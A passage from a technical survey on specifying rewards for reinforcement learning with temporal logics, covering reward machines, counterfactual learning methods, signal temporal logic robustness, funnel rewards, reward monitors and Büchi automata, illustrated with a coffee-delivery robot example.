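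Now suppose the robot earns its reward only after completing both the errand and the stay, in either order. The combined automaton needs 3 × 4 = 12 states to record the progress of the errand and the count. With seven cells, this makes 84 pairs of cell and automaton state, of which 36 can occur. The robot can wait two steps at the start, which brings the automaton to (No coffee, Done), and then run the errand. It finishes at step 11, for a return of 0.9^10, or about 0.35. Waiting at the charger on the way from the coffee machine to the office is just as fast.

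If the stay has to come after the delivery, six states are enough: No coffee, Coffee, three counts after the delivery, and Done. The count doesn't matter before the delivery, so the automaton doesn't record it until then. The number of states therefore grows by addition when tasks have a fixed order and by multiplication when they can progress side by side. Camacho and colleagues give a general upper bound of m₁ × … × mₙ states for a machine that combines n reward formulas whose automata have m₁ to mₙ states. Ten unordered errands with three states each could need 3^10, or 59,049, states.

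Deadlines also add states, because the automaton has to count down. The rule about returning to the charger within five steps of a delivery needs eight states in the corridor: one with no obligation, one for carrying coffee, five for the countdown and one for a violation. With a deadline of 3,000 steps, the countdown alone would need 3,000 states. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* instead handles durations with a memory list that is part of the product state.

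A single short formula can also produce a large automaton. Brafman and colleagues first build a nondeterministic automaton (NFA), which can have several possible next states for the same label and accepts a trace if at least one path ends in an accepting state. They then convert it into a DFA. Each DFA state is a set of states the NFA could be in, so an NFA with n states can produce a DFA with 2^n states.

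To check whether the robot was at the charger exactly ten steps ago, an NFA needs 12 states: one to wait in, and a chain of 11 that it can enter at any visit to the charger. The equivalent DFA must record whether the robot was at the charger at each of the last eleven steps, including the present one, so it needs 2^11, or 2,048, states. The NFA can itself be exponentially larger than the formula, so the whole translation is doubly exponential in the worst case. Brafman and colleagues note that the DFA is usually of manageable size in practice. Their method can also generate states only as a run reaches them, instead of building the whole automaton in advance, but the result may not be minimal.

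### Reward machines

A designer can also write the machine directly. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced reward machines for this purpose. They argued that someone has to program the reward function anyway, so the agent may as well see its structure. In the revised definition of their later paper, *Reward Machines*, a machine consists of:

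- U, a finite set of states, with a starting state u₀;
- F, a set of terminal states, which can be empty;
- δᵤ, which gives the next machine state for each state and label;
- δᵣ, which assigns a reward function r(s, a, s′) to each state in U.

The 2018 version of reward machines attached reward functions to transitions and had no terminal states. A simple reward machine, such as the corridor's table, assigns a number to each pair of state and label instead of a function. Parac and colleagues use a variant with one accepting and one rejecting state, in which the reward depends only on the machine's states before and after the step.

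An LTLf formula only separates the traces that satisfy it from those that don't. A reward machine also specifies how much reward the agent gets and when, and it can contain loops. If the corridor machine returns to No coffee after each delivery instead of ending the episode, the robot earns 1 for every delivery, and the machine needs two states. A designer who wants to save energy can subtract 0.01 for every move but not for waiting, though this penalty depends on the action and so requires the full definition with reward functions.

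Every per-state reward is a reward machine with one state. With more states, a machine can distinguish any histories that regular expressions can, so it can check whether an event has happened an even number of times but can't count events without limit. Someone who writes a machine by hand has to work out what its states must record, which the translation would do if they wrote a formula. Some researchers instead learn the machine from data.

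Camacho and colleagues propose reward machines as a common format. Designers could write tasks in LTLf, past LTL, LDLf, regular expressions or parts of the programming language Golog, and software would translate them into reward machines. Researchers would then need learning algorithms only for reward machines, not for each language.

### Learning for every machine state at once

The simplest way to learn with a reward machine is to run Q-learning on the product, with a table entry for each cell, machine state and action. Each real step then updates one entry. But an agent that has the machine can calculate what the same step would have earned in any other machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this calculation in a method called counterfactual experiences for reward machines, or CRM. After each real step from s to s′, CRM looks up the reward and the next machine state for every non-terminal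 machine state u, and gives each result to the learning algorithm as a training example.

Suppose the corridor robot moves from cell 5 to cell 6 without coffee. CRM produces two examples:

- (5, No coffee) to (6, No coffee), reward 0, which actually happened;
- (5, Coffee) to (6, Delivered), reward 1, which would have happened with coffee.

The robot can therefore learn how to deliver coffee before it has ever fetched any. If it chooses each move in cells 1 to 5 by a fair coin toss, then on average it makes its first real delivery after 63 steps but first enters the office after 27. With CRM, this first entry gives it its first example of a rewarded delivery.

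The method requires an off-policy algorithm, meaning one that can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen. Q-learning and the neural-network methods DQN and DDPG are all off-policy. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that CRM with tabular Q-learning still converges to an optimal policy if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. In the proof, they argue that the synthetic examples follow the environment's true transition probabilities because the machine's state does not affect how the environment changes.

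By the same argument, CRM helps less if a full cup makes the robot slower. The environment's state then has to include the cup, so a step without the cup provides no information about a step with it. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) studies a related case in which the effect of an action depends on history but the reward doesn't. Its automaton tracks the effects of actions instead of their rewards.

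The 2018 algorithm, Q-learning for reward machines, used the same idea but kept a separate estimate for each machine state. The two methods are identical with tables, but with neural networks CRM trains one network that takes the machine state as an input, while the older method trains a separate one for each state.

Toro Icarte and colleagues also developed a hierarchical method, HRM. It learns a separate policy, called an option, for each transition between machine states, and a higher-level policy that chooses among the options. In the corridor, one option gets coffee and another delivers it. Each option earns a bonus when it causes its transition, so the agent gets feedback before it completes the whole task. The agent can also train all the options on the same experience.

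The weakness of HRM is that each option learns to finish its own part as quickly as possible, regardless of what comes next. Suppose there is a second coffee machine in cell 5 and the robot starts in cell 2. The option for getting coffee takes the robot to cell 0, which is two steps away, and the office is then six steps further. Going to cell 5 takes three steps, but the whole errand takes four steps instead of eight. HRM can therefore settle on a suboptimal policy even with tables and unlimited training.

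### The experiments in *Reward Machines*

The 2018 experiments covered only agents that learned several tasks at once, which led some readers to believe that the method worked only in that setting. The later paper therefore also tested single tasks. It compared CRM and HRM with ordinary learning on the product. That baseline also had access to the machine's state, so the differences come from how the algorithms used the machine, not from the extra memory.

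The office gridworld had four tasks, such as delivering both coffee and mail without stepping on a decoration. Over 60 runs, CRM quickly learned to solve all four optimally and far outperformed the baseline. HRM learned faster at first but ended with suboptimal policies. On the hardest task alone, again over 60 runs, CRM's lead over the baseline was smaller.

In a Minecraft-like grid, the agent had to gather materials and make objects. There were ten tasks and ten random maps, with six runs on each. Rewards were rarer here, and the gap was much larger. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe Q-learning alone as hopeless in this environment. They also used a continuous environment, where the agent had to touch moving balls in a given order. For this they replaced the tables with neural networks and ran two trials on each of ten maps. CRM again reached the best policies.

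The last two tasks, with 20 runs each, used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. In the first, the robot had 1,000 steps to run back and forth between two points and earned a reward of 1,000 for each lap. By the end of training, CRM averaged nine laps and HRM about six. HRM ran at full speed to each point and overshot it, while CRM learned to slow down before turning. The baseline was still no better than random behaviour after 30 million steps, which took more than three days of computation.

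Toro Icarte and colleagues designed the second task to favour HRM. The robot had to run past a series of markers and earned a reward of 1,000 only at the last one. Counterfactual examples rarely help here, because a step near the start earns nothing in any machine state. HRM, which gives a bonus at every marker, learned to finish in under 90 steps. CRM reached the end in about 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable.

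CRM and HRM need fewer steps in the environment, but they usually do more computation per step. CRM makes one update for each machine state and HRM one for each transition it learns. When the agent learns several tasks, both methods also make updates for the machines of the other tasks. The average running times were:

| Environment | Baseline | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, four tasks | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
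| Minecraft-like grid, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
| Moving balls, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |
| HalfCheetah, laps | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |

With several tasks, HRM took longer than CRM in every environment. On the HalfCheetah laps, both were faster than the baseline.

The extra computation is worthwhile when steps are hard to collect, as they are for a physical robot, or when the baseline never finds a reward. All of these experiments assumed a labelling function that makes no mistakes.

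### First-order formulas and hindsight

The designer also has to program the labelling function. In a warehouse, the fact "the robot has reached the right box" might mean that the robot is within a distance r of a given point, and that the box has the identifier H123 and weighs less than 10. In ordinary LTLf, this is a single true-or-false fact, and the designer writes separate code to compute it. *Do It for HER* puts the whole condition into the formula, using LTLf modulo theories, a logic whose basic facts are first-order formulas. These can contain arithmetic, comparisons and quantifiers such as "for all".

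At each step, a general-purpose solver determines which of these conditions hold. The method replaces each condition with a letter, which turns the formula into ordinary LTLf, and then builds the DFA and the product as before. The full logic is undecidable, so the paper excludes terms that refer to a variable's value at the next step, but keeps temporal operators such as X. Whether the solver can always give an answer then depends only on the kind of arithmetic or data in the conditions.

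*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) similarly removes the separate labelling function, by putting formulas about the raw observation on the machine's transitions. Its algorithms produced the same results as existing reward machine methods, so the approach is more convenient but does not learn faster.

*Do It for HER* also addresses sparse rewards, by combining CRM with hindsight experience replay (HER). When a run misses its goal, HER stores a copy with the goal changed to the state the run reached. In the corridor, a run that ends in cell 4 with coffee becomes a successful example of reaching (4, Coffee). The neural network receives the goal as an input, so it can learn from these artificial successes how to reach other goals. By varying both the machine state (CRM) and the goal (HER), the combined method turns each real experience into 2|Q| artificial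 ones, where |Q| is the number of automaton states.

The paper tested the methods on four parking tasks with a simulated car, with 20 runs for each method. In the hardest task, the car had to pass two checkpoints in either order and then park in a given spot at the correct angle. Only the combination of CRM and HER learned to do this. On three tasks with a simulated two-jointed arm, the combination learned faster on two, but no method was best on all three. The algorithms needed larger training batches to learn anything useful on the hardest parking task than on the other parking tasks, so the result there depends partly on tuning.

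### Petri nets from behaviour trees

*A Reward-Petri-Net Interpretation of Temporal Behavior Trees* (Schmeil, Waxenegger-Wilfing and Schirmer, 2026) addresses tasks that progress side by side. The leaves of a temporal behaviour tree are LTL formulas, and its inner nodes combine them. A sequence node requires its branches to be satisfied in order, a fallback node requires at least one of them to be satisfied, and a parallel node requires a chosen number of them to be. For the corridor, a parallel node could require both the stay at the charger and a sequence of "eventually coffee" and "eventually office".

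They translate the tree into a Petri net, a diagram of places and transitions in which tokens mark the current progress. A transition fires when its input places hold enough tokens and its condition is true. Firing moves the tokens on and, in a reward Petri net, gives a reward. One token can track the errand while another tracks the stay, so the net needs places for each task but not for every combination. Ten unordered errands need about ten times as many places as one errand, whereas a machine would need 59,049 states.

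This makes the description smaller but does not reduce the number of states in the product, because the tokens can still be in as many combinations as before and each combination is a separate state. The product also includes only the positions of the tokens, not the states of the automata that check the leaves. For a leaf such as the three-step stay, the agent would therefore not see the count unless the designer added it or split the leaf into smaller ones.

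The designer can choose how to divide the reward among the nodes, for example by giving more to later subgoals. If a leaf's formula becomes impossible to satisfy, the agent receives a small penalty and the leaf starts again, so an agent can complete the net without satisfying the original tree. Schmeil and colleagues give the example of a rule that a fact must always hold, where a run that breaks the rule once can still count as a success. They prove that the net and the tree agree when no leaf fails. In their experiments the penalty was 1% of the reward for the node, so the agent lost little reward by breaking a rule.

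They tested the method in five MiniGrid environments, in which an agent with a limited field of view must find keys, move obstacles, open doors and pick up an object. All agents used PPO, a common policy-learning algorithm, with five runs per setting. One group received only MiniGrid's standard reward. The other three also observed the net's state. Of these, one received a reward for the whole tree only, one received equal rewards for all nodes, and one received rising rewards for successive leaves.

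With the trees, agents learned in environments where ordinary PPO failed. Rewarding only the whole tree could help, which suggests that part of the benefit came from the added memory, but results varied widely between runs. Dividing the reward among the nodes worked better, and rising rewards had a slight advantage in the two hardest environments. The trees also contained much human knowledge about which subgoals to pursue. Schmeil and colleagues did not test a reward machine with the same subgoals, so their experiments don't show whether the Petri net itself improves learning.

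## Degrees of satisfaction as rewards

The formula F(coffee ∧ F office) is false both for a robot that nearly finishes the errand, carrying its coffee as far as cell 5, and for one that never leaves the charger. A reward for satisfying the formula is therefore 0 in both cases and does not show how close a failed run came. Rewarding the change from No coffee to Coffee splits the errand into two parts, but each part still gives no reward until it is complete.

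Robustness replaces the truth value with a number that measures how strongly a trace satisfies or violates a formula, so a near miss can score higher than a complete failure. This number is easy to compute from a finished trace but awkward to use as a reward, because it depends on the whole trace rather than on the current step alone.

### Computing robustness

Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, made robustness the objective of a reinforcement learning agent. The score of a formula at time t comes from the scores of its parts:

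- A predicate x > c scores x − c, and x < c scores c − x, using the value of x at time t.
- ¬φ scores the negative of φ.
- φ ∧ ψ scores the smaller of the two scores, and φ ∨ ψ the larger.
- F φ scores the largest value that φ takes in the operator's time window.
- G φ scores the smallest value that φ takes in the window.

Li and colleagues also give a rule for "until". Each time t′ in the window has a value, which is the smaller of the score of ψ at t′ and the lowest score of φ before t′. The score of φ U ψ is the largest of these values.

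Suppose a signal x takes the values 1, 2, 3.5, 4.2 and 2. The predicates score as follows:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 2 |
| x > 3 | −2 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | −1 |
| x > 0 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 2 |
| x < 3.8 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 1.8 |

"Eventually above 3" scores 1.2, the largest number in its row. "Always above 0" scores 1, the smallest in its row, and the two together score 1. "Below 3.8 until above 3" scores 0.5, which comes from step 2. Step 3 has a higher value of x but gives only 0.3, because by then the signal has come within 0.3 of the limit of 3.8.

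A positive score means that the trace satisfies the formula, a negative score means that it doesn't, and a score of exactly 0 could mean either. The size of the score is a margin of error. The two conditions together score 1, so both remain true if noise shifts each value by less than 1.

### What the minimum hides

The timed version of the coffee errand was F₀₋₅(x < 0.5 ∧ F₀₋₁₀(x > 5.5)), where x is the cell number. Its robustness for several runs is:

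| Run | Robustness |
|---|---|
| Fetch coffee and deliver it | 0.5 |
| Fetch coffee, stop in cell 5 | −0.5 |
| Fetch coffee, stop in cell 4 | −1.5 |
| Fetch coffee, stop at the charger | −2.5 |
| Go straight to the office and stay there | −2.5 |
| Stay at the charger | −2.5 |

The score rises with each cell the robot crosses as it carries the coffee from the charger to the office, but it does not improve during the six steps from the charger to the coffee machine and back. The rule for "and" takes the minimum of the parts' scores, so progress on one part of a task does not raise the overall score while another part has a lower score.

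Li and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the agent concentrates on whichever part scores lowest. That works only if the parts use comparable scales. With the gripper signal h (1 with coffee, 0 without), the condition x > 5.5 ∧ h > 0.5 scores −0.5 both for a robot in the office without coffee and for a robot in cell 5 with coffee. Measuring the corridor in centimetres would make these scores unequal without changing the task.

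Li and colleagues had the same problem of mismatched scales with a real robot that placed bread in a toaster. Its gripper position ranged from 0 to 100, so they rescaled the gripper scores by hand to match the distance scores. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh warn in *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications* that such mismatches can make training erratic.

### Why the score is not a per-state reward

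The final state alone can't determine the reward. The signal 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 ends at the same value as the signal in the example above, but it scores −1 on "eventually above 3", while the earlier signal scores 1.2. In the corridor, a robot standing in the office may score 0.5 or −2.5, depending on whether it went to the coffee machine in time.

The best action can also depend on the time left. In an example from Aksaray and colleagues, an agent at 2 must exceed 3 at some time before a deadline. If only one step remains, it has to move towards the target, but if the whole period remains, it can move away first and still succeed.

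Robustness also lacks the form that Q-learning requires, because Q-learning maximises a sum of rewards and robustness is built from maxima and minima. Its exact value may also be unavailable until the formula's horizon has passed, which is the length of trace needed to evaluate the formula. The lengths of nested windows add up, so the timed errand has a horizon of 5 + 10 = 15 steps.

### Scoring the finished episode

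The simplest remedy is to give the episode's score as a single reward when the episode ends. Li and colleagues do this with truncated linear temporal logic (TLTL), which combines predicates on real-valued states with temporal operators that need no time windows. They designed TLTL because STL would require a deadline for every part of a task such as putting a beer in the fridge, and a badly chosen deadline could make the task impossible for the robot.

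The learning algorithm doesn't need a reward at each step. It collects a batch of runs and weights each one in proportion to e^(R/η), where R is the run's robustness and η is a positive number that the algorithm computes. It then averages the policy's parameters using these weights. If η is 1, a run with a robustness of 0.5 gets about 20 times the weight of a run with a robustness of −2.5. The method learned a toast-placing task on a physical robot.

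This removes the problem of history but not that of credit assignment. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh object that a score for a whole episode influences every state in it equally, including states where the agent acted well before the run failed.

### Scoring slices of the trace

Balakrishnan and Deshmukh instead cut the trace into slices of bounded length. For formulas of the form G φ or F φ, they drop the outer operator, score φ from each step to the end of the slice, and use that score as the step's reward. The agent has to wait for a slice to end before learning from it, but not for the whole episode to end.

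For G F(x > 3) and the slice 1, 2, 3.5, 4.2, 2, the rewards are the scores of F(x > 3) from each step onward: 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 and −1. The last reward is negative only because the slice ends there, and the signal might exceed 3 again one step later.

In the cart-pole experiment, where an agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright, the slices were 15 steps long. Early in training, the agent kept the pole up longer than one with the usual reward. A simulated drone, with slices of 100 steps, also learned faster than it did with a hand-tuned reward. However, the rewards only approximate the formula. Without the outer operator, F φ and G φ give the same rewards, although "reach the office at some time" and "stay in the office at all times" are different tasks. The reward for a step also depends on later states in the slice, so it is not strictly a per-state reward.

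### Keeping a window of past states

Aksaray and colleagues restore a per-state reward by enlarging the state. They consider formulas F φ and G φ with a time window on the outer operator, and define each new state as the recent part of the trace needed to score φ. They call the result a τ-MDP, where τ is the number of original states in each new one. For F₀₋₂₀ G₀₋₂(|x − 3| < 0.5), the task of staying at the charger, three consecutive cells are enough.

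They still have to turn the outer maximum into a sum. For this they use an approximation called log-sum-exp:

max(ρ₁, …, ρₙ) ≈ (1/β) log(e^(βρ₁) + … + e^(βρₙ)).

The agent can then receive e^(βρ) at each step, where ρ is the score of φ on the current window. A larger β makes the approximation closer. For "eventually above 3" on the example signal, the approximation gives 1.76 with β = 1 and 1.206 with β = 5, and the true value is 1.2. The same method works for "always" with the signs reversed. Aksaray and colleagues derive bounds on how much the approximation can worsen the result.

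This approach can need many states, because the number of windows grows exponentially with the horizon. If the corridor robot can move left, move right or wait, there are 53 possible windows of three cells. The inner part of the timed errand has a horizon of ten steps, so it needs windows of eleven cells, and there are 221,805 of these. A counting automaton would need only a few dozen memory states for the same deadlines.

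*Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) needs even longer windows because it measures temporal robustness, which is how far a trace can shift in time without changing whether it satisfies φ. The window must cover the horizon of φ plus the extra steps needed to check the shifts.

### Funnels for timed tasks

Saxena, Sandeep and Jagtap (2022), in *Funnel-based Reward Shaping for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid storing past states by making the reward depend on time. Almost any state is acceptable early in the task, but the required score rises as the deadline approaches, so the gap between it and the best possible score narrows like a funnel.

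Let ψ be a condition on a single state, ρ(s) its robustness in state s and ρmax the highest robustness that any state can have. The funnel's width at time t is

w(t) = (w₀ − w₁)e^(−lt) + w₁,

and the reward is

r(s, t) = ρ(s) − (ρmax − w(t)).

The expression in brackets is the required score at time t, so the reward is positive if the state exceeds the requirement. The starting width w₀ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores, and w₁ is a small positive final width. The designer chooses a time t* by which the condition should hold and sets the decay rate to

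l = (1/t*) ln((w₀ − w₁)/(ρmax − w₁)).

This makes w(t*) equal to ρmax, so the required score at t* is 0. The paper's text gives the width at t* as 0, which doesn't match its formula. For "always", t* is the start of the window, and for "eventually", it can be any time in the window.

Suppose the corridor robot should be at the charger from step 10 to step 12. The score 0.5 − |x − 3| ranges from −2.5 in cells 0 and 6 to 0.5 in cell 3, so w₀ is 3. With w₁ = 0.1 and t* = 10, the decay rate is about 0.198. The required score rises from −2.5 at step 0 to −0.68 at step 5 and 0 at step 10. At step 5, the robot therefore earns about 0.18 in cell 4 but −0.82 in cell 5. At step 10, it earns −0.5 in cell 4 and a positive reward only at the charger.

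When a second task has a later window, its funnel starts when the first window closes. While two windows overlap, the agent receives the smaller of the two rewards, so it can't make up for neglecting one task by doing well on the other. For example, if one task gives 0.18 and the other −0.3, the agent receives −0.3. The paper's pseudocode starts this minimum at 0, which would prevent the reward from ever being positive, but the written formula doesn't have this problem.

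The agent needs to observe the state and the time, but not the history. But the method covers fewer formulas. Except in "eventually always", the condition inside a temporal operator must concern a single state, so the method can't handle the nested coffee errand. A designer could replace the errand with fixed time windows, such as coffee by step 5 and the office between steps 9 and 15. The funnel is also stricter than "eventually". Since the required score keeps rising after t*, a robot that reaches its goal and leaves before the window closes loses reward, even though it has satisfied the formula.

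Saxena and colleagues trained a simulated mobile robot to stay within 2 units of one point from step 900 to step 1,300, and within 2 units of another from step 1,600 to step 2,000. The robot learned the task with the funnel, but not when its reward was the plain robustness of the current target. They also compared the funnel with an earlier method that replaces the stored history with flags and ignores robustness. On a task where the best possible score was 1, the funnel method scored 0.938 and the flag method 0.102, and each took just under four hours to train. That comparison covers one task, and only the funnel method was designed to maximise the score. Saxena and colleagues give no formal guarantee that an agent trained this way satisfies the formula.

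### Quantitative reward monitors

The reward monitors of Adalat and Belardinelli produce a score at every step without storing a window. They use a quantitative version of LTLf in which each fact holds to a degree between 0 and 1. In the cart-pole task, for example, "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 at an angle of 0.209 radians, about 12 degrees. The rules are the same as for robustness, except that ¬φ scores 1 minus the score of φ. Because every fact is scored from 0 to 1, mismatched scales are less of a problem, although the designer still has to choose the range of measurements that each score covers.

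A monitor is a finite-state machine with registers, which are memory cells for numbers. Its construction follows the formula:

- For a basic fact, a register stores the fact's degree.
- For ¬φ, it stores 1 minus the value for φ.
- For φ ∧ ψ, it stores the smaller of the two values.
- For F φ, it stores the largest value of φ so far.
- For G φ, it stores the smallest value of φ so far.
- For φ U ψ, the registers track the lowest value of φ, the highest value of ψ, and the best result of combining them.

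After each step, the monitor updates its registers and gives a reward equal to the value of the whole formula multiplied by a weight that the designer chooses. Suppose "office" holds to degree x/6 at position x in the corridor. A robot that walks right from the charger gets 0.67, 0.83 and 1 for F office. A robot that walks left gets 0.5 at every step, since its best position so far is still the charger. Once the agent violates a safety condition, the monitor replaces all other rewards with a fixed value of 0 or less for the rest of the run.

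Adalat and Belardinelli prove that the number of states and transitions in the monitor grows only linearly with the length of the formula. Each part of the formula has a small machine, a chain of states that ends in a loop of one or two states. The machines advance together, one step at a time, so combining them produces few new states. The linear bound doesn't count the values in the registers, so it can't be compared directly with the size of a DFA, which can be doubly exponential in the formula's length. The monitor's states record little more than how many steps have passed, and the registers hold the rest of the memory.

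The difference matters for their claim that a memoryless policy on the product is enough. They define the product's state as a pair of monitor state and environment state, without the registers. Their proof assumes that the reward depends only on this pair, but it also depends on the registers. Suppose the corridor robot has to visit both the coffee machine and the office, in either order, and can't wait. The monitor for F coffee ∧ F office alternates between two states, which adds no information because the robot's cell already shows whether the number of steps is odd or even. A deterministic policy on these pairs always goes the same way at cell 3, so it never visits both ends. The registers show which end the robot has visited, and a policy that can read them finishes in nine steps.

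Adding the register values to the state makes the argument valid again, because the next register values and the reward then depend only on the current state and the new label. But this makes the product larger, and with real-valued facts it can be infinite. A table would then work only with rounding, though a neural network could take the registers as extra inputs.

The printed construction also mishandles nested operators. It starts the register for an inner "eventually" at the beginning of the trace, not when the outer condition holds. For F(coffee ∧ F office), a robot that visits the office and then the coffee machine would get a score of 1. A robot that correctly gets coffee first and then visits the office would get 0, because no office visit has been recorded when it reaches the coffee machine. The paper's correctness theorem therefore can't hold for the rules as printed. None of the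 formulas in the paper's twelve test environments has this ordered form, so the experiments wouldn't have revealed the error. In those environments, the monitors beat hand-made rewards on only a few tasks.

### Reward machines for signal temporal logic

*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, by Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, starts from the automaton and adds degrees of satisfaction to it. Its objective is to maximise the probability of satisfying the formula rather than the expected robustness. A policy that scores 10 in a fifth of its runs and −1 in the rest fails to satisfy the formula four times out of five, but its expected robustness is 1.2, higher than that of a policy that satisfies the formula every time with a score of 0.5.

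The method first translates the formula into a one-clock alternating timed automaton. Its states are called locations, and a transition can depend on the clock, reset it, or branch. At an "or" branch, at least one continuation must succeed, and the agent uses an extra action to choose which one to follow. At an "and" branch, the automaton splits into copies that must all succeed.

In the paper's example, a robot should eventually reach the region from 3 to 5 and, from then on, return within one time unit whenever it leaves. The agent first decides when to commit to this rule. After that, each departure starts a copy from the main location with its own clock, set to 0. The copy moves to an accepting location if the robot returns in time and to a rejecting one otherwise.

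A memory list tracks the copies. Each entry contains a clock value and a probability for each location. At an "and" branch, the two continuations split the probability equally, and a continuation that resets its clock becomes a new entry. The reward at each step is a constant, here 0.1, times the total probability in accepting locations, which include the main one.

Robustness enters through the predicates. Near the edge of the region, the machine treats the robot as partly inside and partly outside, as if its position were noisy. At the edge itself the probability of being inside is 0.5, and it rises to 1 half a unit further in. The paper follows four steps of a run:

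1. The robot is at 1.4, and the agent commits to the rule. All the probability moves to the main location, so the reward is 0.1.
2. At 3.1, the robot is inside with probability 0.6. The other 0.4 counts as a departure. Half of it returns to the main location and half starts a new entry. The main location now has 0.8, and the reward is 0.08.
3. At 5.0, on the edge, the probability of being inside is 0.5. Of the 0.8 in the main location, 0.6 remains there and 0.2 starts a third entry. The second entry's clock is at 0.9, still within the limit, so half of its 0.2 counts as a return and becomes accepting. The accepting total is 0.7, and the reward is 0.07.
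4. At 3.8, the robot is well inside. The third entry's clock is at 0.3, so its 0.2 becomes accepting. The second entry's clock has reached 1.2, so its remaining 0.1 is rejected. The accepting total is 0.9, and the reward is 0.09.

The robot has not left the region since step 2, yet it has permanently lost a tenth of the possible reward by staying close to the edge. This pushes the agent towards the middle, but it also lets runs that satisfy the formula earn different rewards. Sharing probability equally at "and" branches likewise gives partial credit for satisfying one half of a condition, whereas robustness would take the minimum of the two halves.

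Bozkurt and colleagues prove that, with a suitable discounting rule, a policy whose expected return is 1, the maximum, satisfies the formula with probability 1. The guarantee gives no precise result for policies with lower expected returns, and it requires that the memory list never overflows. They give the list a fixed capacity, and once it is full, the machine discards new entries and their probability as if they had been rejected.

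Their experiments used five simulated control tasks, one balancing a pole on a cart and four moving different kinds of robot arm or hand. The formulas concerned one position signal, x. In the partial task, x had to exceed 3, later fall below −3, and always stay between −6 and 6. The full task also required x to return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps after every visit to either target. Episodes lasted up to 500 steps, and the memory list held up to 50 entries.

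All agents used PPO and trained for 400,000 steps with five random seeds. One set of baselines received the last 5, 50 or 500 values of the signal as extra inputs. Another used a recurrent network, which learns what to remember. Both received the formula's current robustness as their reward at each step.

On the partial task, the reward machine quickly reached 100% satisfaction and beat the baselines everywhere except in Fetch, one of the arm tasks, where the baselines were competitive. On the full task, the baselines got much worse, while the reward machine reached optimal or nearly optimal satisfaction rates. A version with hard edges instead of probabilities satisfied the formulas about as often, but usually with lower robustness. The highest possible robustness was 1.5, which an agent gets by turning round at 4.5 and −4.5, halfway between the target's edge and the safety limit. This figure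 is correct only if "and" takes the minimum, although the paper's definition has "max".

The results support the combination of compact memory and automaton-based reward, but they don't show how much each contributed, because the baselines differed in both. The experiments didn't include funnels or other specialised STL methods. The agents used an ordinary discount factor of 0.99 instead of the rule assumed in the proof, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

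### Formulas as events in a reward machine

*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) has the designer specify the reward machine and uses STL only to define the events that trigger its transitions. An event can then span several steps, such as driving too close to another car for ten steps, without the machine needing a state for each step.

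To detect events during an episode, their software computes a robustness interval, which contains every final score that is still possible. Suppose the corridor task is F₀₋₁₀(x > 5.5) and the robot has so far got no further than cell 4. Its final score will be between −1.5 and 0.5. When it enters cell 6, the lower limit rises to 0.5 and the formula is certain to be true. A transition can fire when the lower limit is high enough or the upper limit is low enough.

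The agent observes the environment and the machine's state, and optionally the robustness of short formulas. Even then, the reward is not always a function of what the agent currently observes. If the ten-step event is about to occur, the next reward depends on how many steps the car has already spent too close, and the machine's state and a single robustness value may not be enough to determine that number. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues recommend short formulas for events and long ones for evaluating finished episodes, although their cart-pole experiment also uses a long formula as an event.

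In the first experiment, an agent had to pick up a key and open a door in grids of different sizes, with five training runs for each. On a 12 by 12 grid, the agent averaged a reward of 0.98 and 27 steps per episode with the reward machine, compared with 0.20 and 926 steps with ordinary PPO. On a 7 by 7 grid there was no real difference. The machine supplied an intermediate goal and a memory of the key, as any reward machine would, so this experiment shows little about STL itself.

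The cart-pole experiment made more use of the logic. The cart had to visit a region on the left and then stay in one on the right. It earned 1 per step at first, 2 after reaching the left region and 10 in the right one. Some agents settled for 2 per step and never crossed over. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues described this behaviour with the formula

F₁₀₀₋₂₀₀ G₀₋₃₀₀(x < 0),

which is true if the cart stays on the left for 300 steps, starting at some time between steps 100 and 200. A second machine ended the episode when the formula became true. All ten training runs then reached a total reward of about 3,000, while without the second machine some remained at about 800. To write this formula, however, the designer first had to know how agents were getting stuck.

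## Behaviour without an end: what rewards can express and what can be learned

Some tasks have no last step. For example, a patrolling robot should keep returning to its charger for as long as it runs. LTL expresses this as GF charger, which has this meaning only on infinite traces. A discounted reward may not express such tasks correctly, and an agent may not be able to learn them reliably from a finite amount of experience.

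### Büchi automata

A Büchi automaton reads an infinite trace one label at a time and accepts the trace if the automaton is in an accepting state infinitely often. It can't check a final state as a DFA does, because the trace never ends. For GF charger, the automaton needs two states, "at the charger" (accepting) and "away". It accepts a robot that waits at the charger forever. It also accepts one that shuttles between the coffee machine and the office, because this robot passes the charger every six steps. It rejects a robot that waits at the charger for a million steps and then leaves for good.

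The ω-regular properties are those that Büchi automata can recognise. They include every property expressible in LTL, but some, such as FG charger (the robot eventually stays at the charger forever), require a nondeterministic automaton. A deterministic Büchi automaton would have to identify the robot's last arrival at the charger when it happens, but whether an arrival is the last depends on what the robot does later.

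A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton solves this by guessing when the robot will stay at the charger for good. In the product with the environment, the guess becomes an extra action, "commit". After the robot commits, a single step away from the charger sends the automaton to a state from which it can never accept. A robot that commits too early can't undo the choice, but it can commit at a different time in the next training episode.

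### Why frequent rewards are not enough

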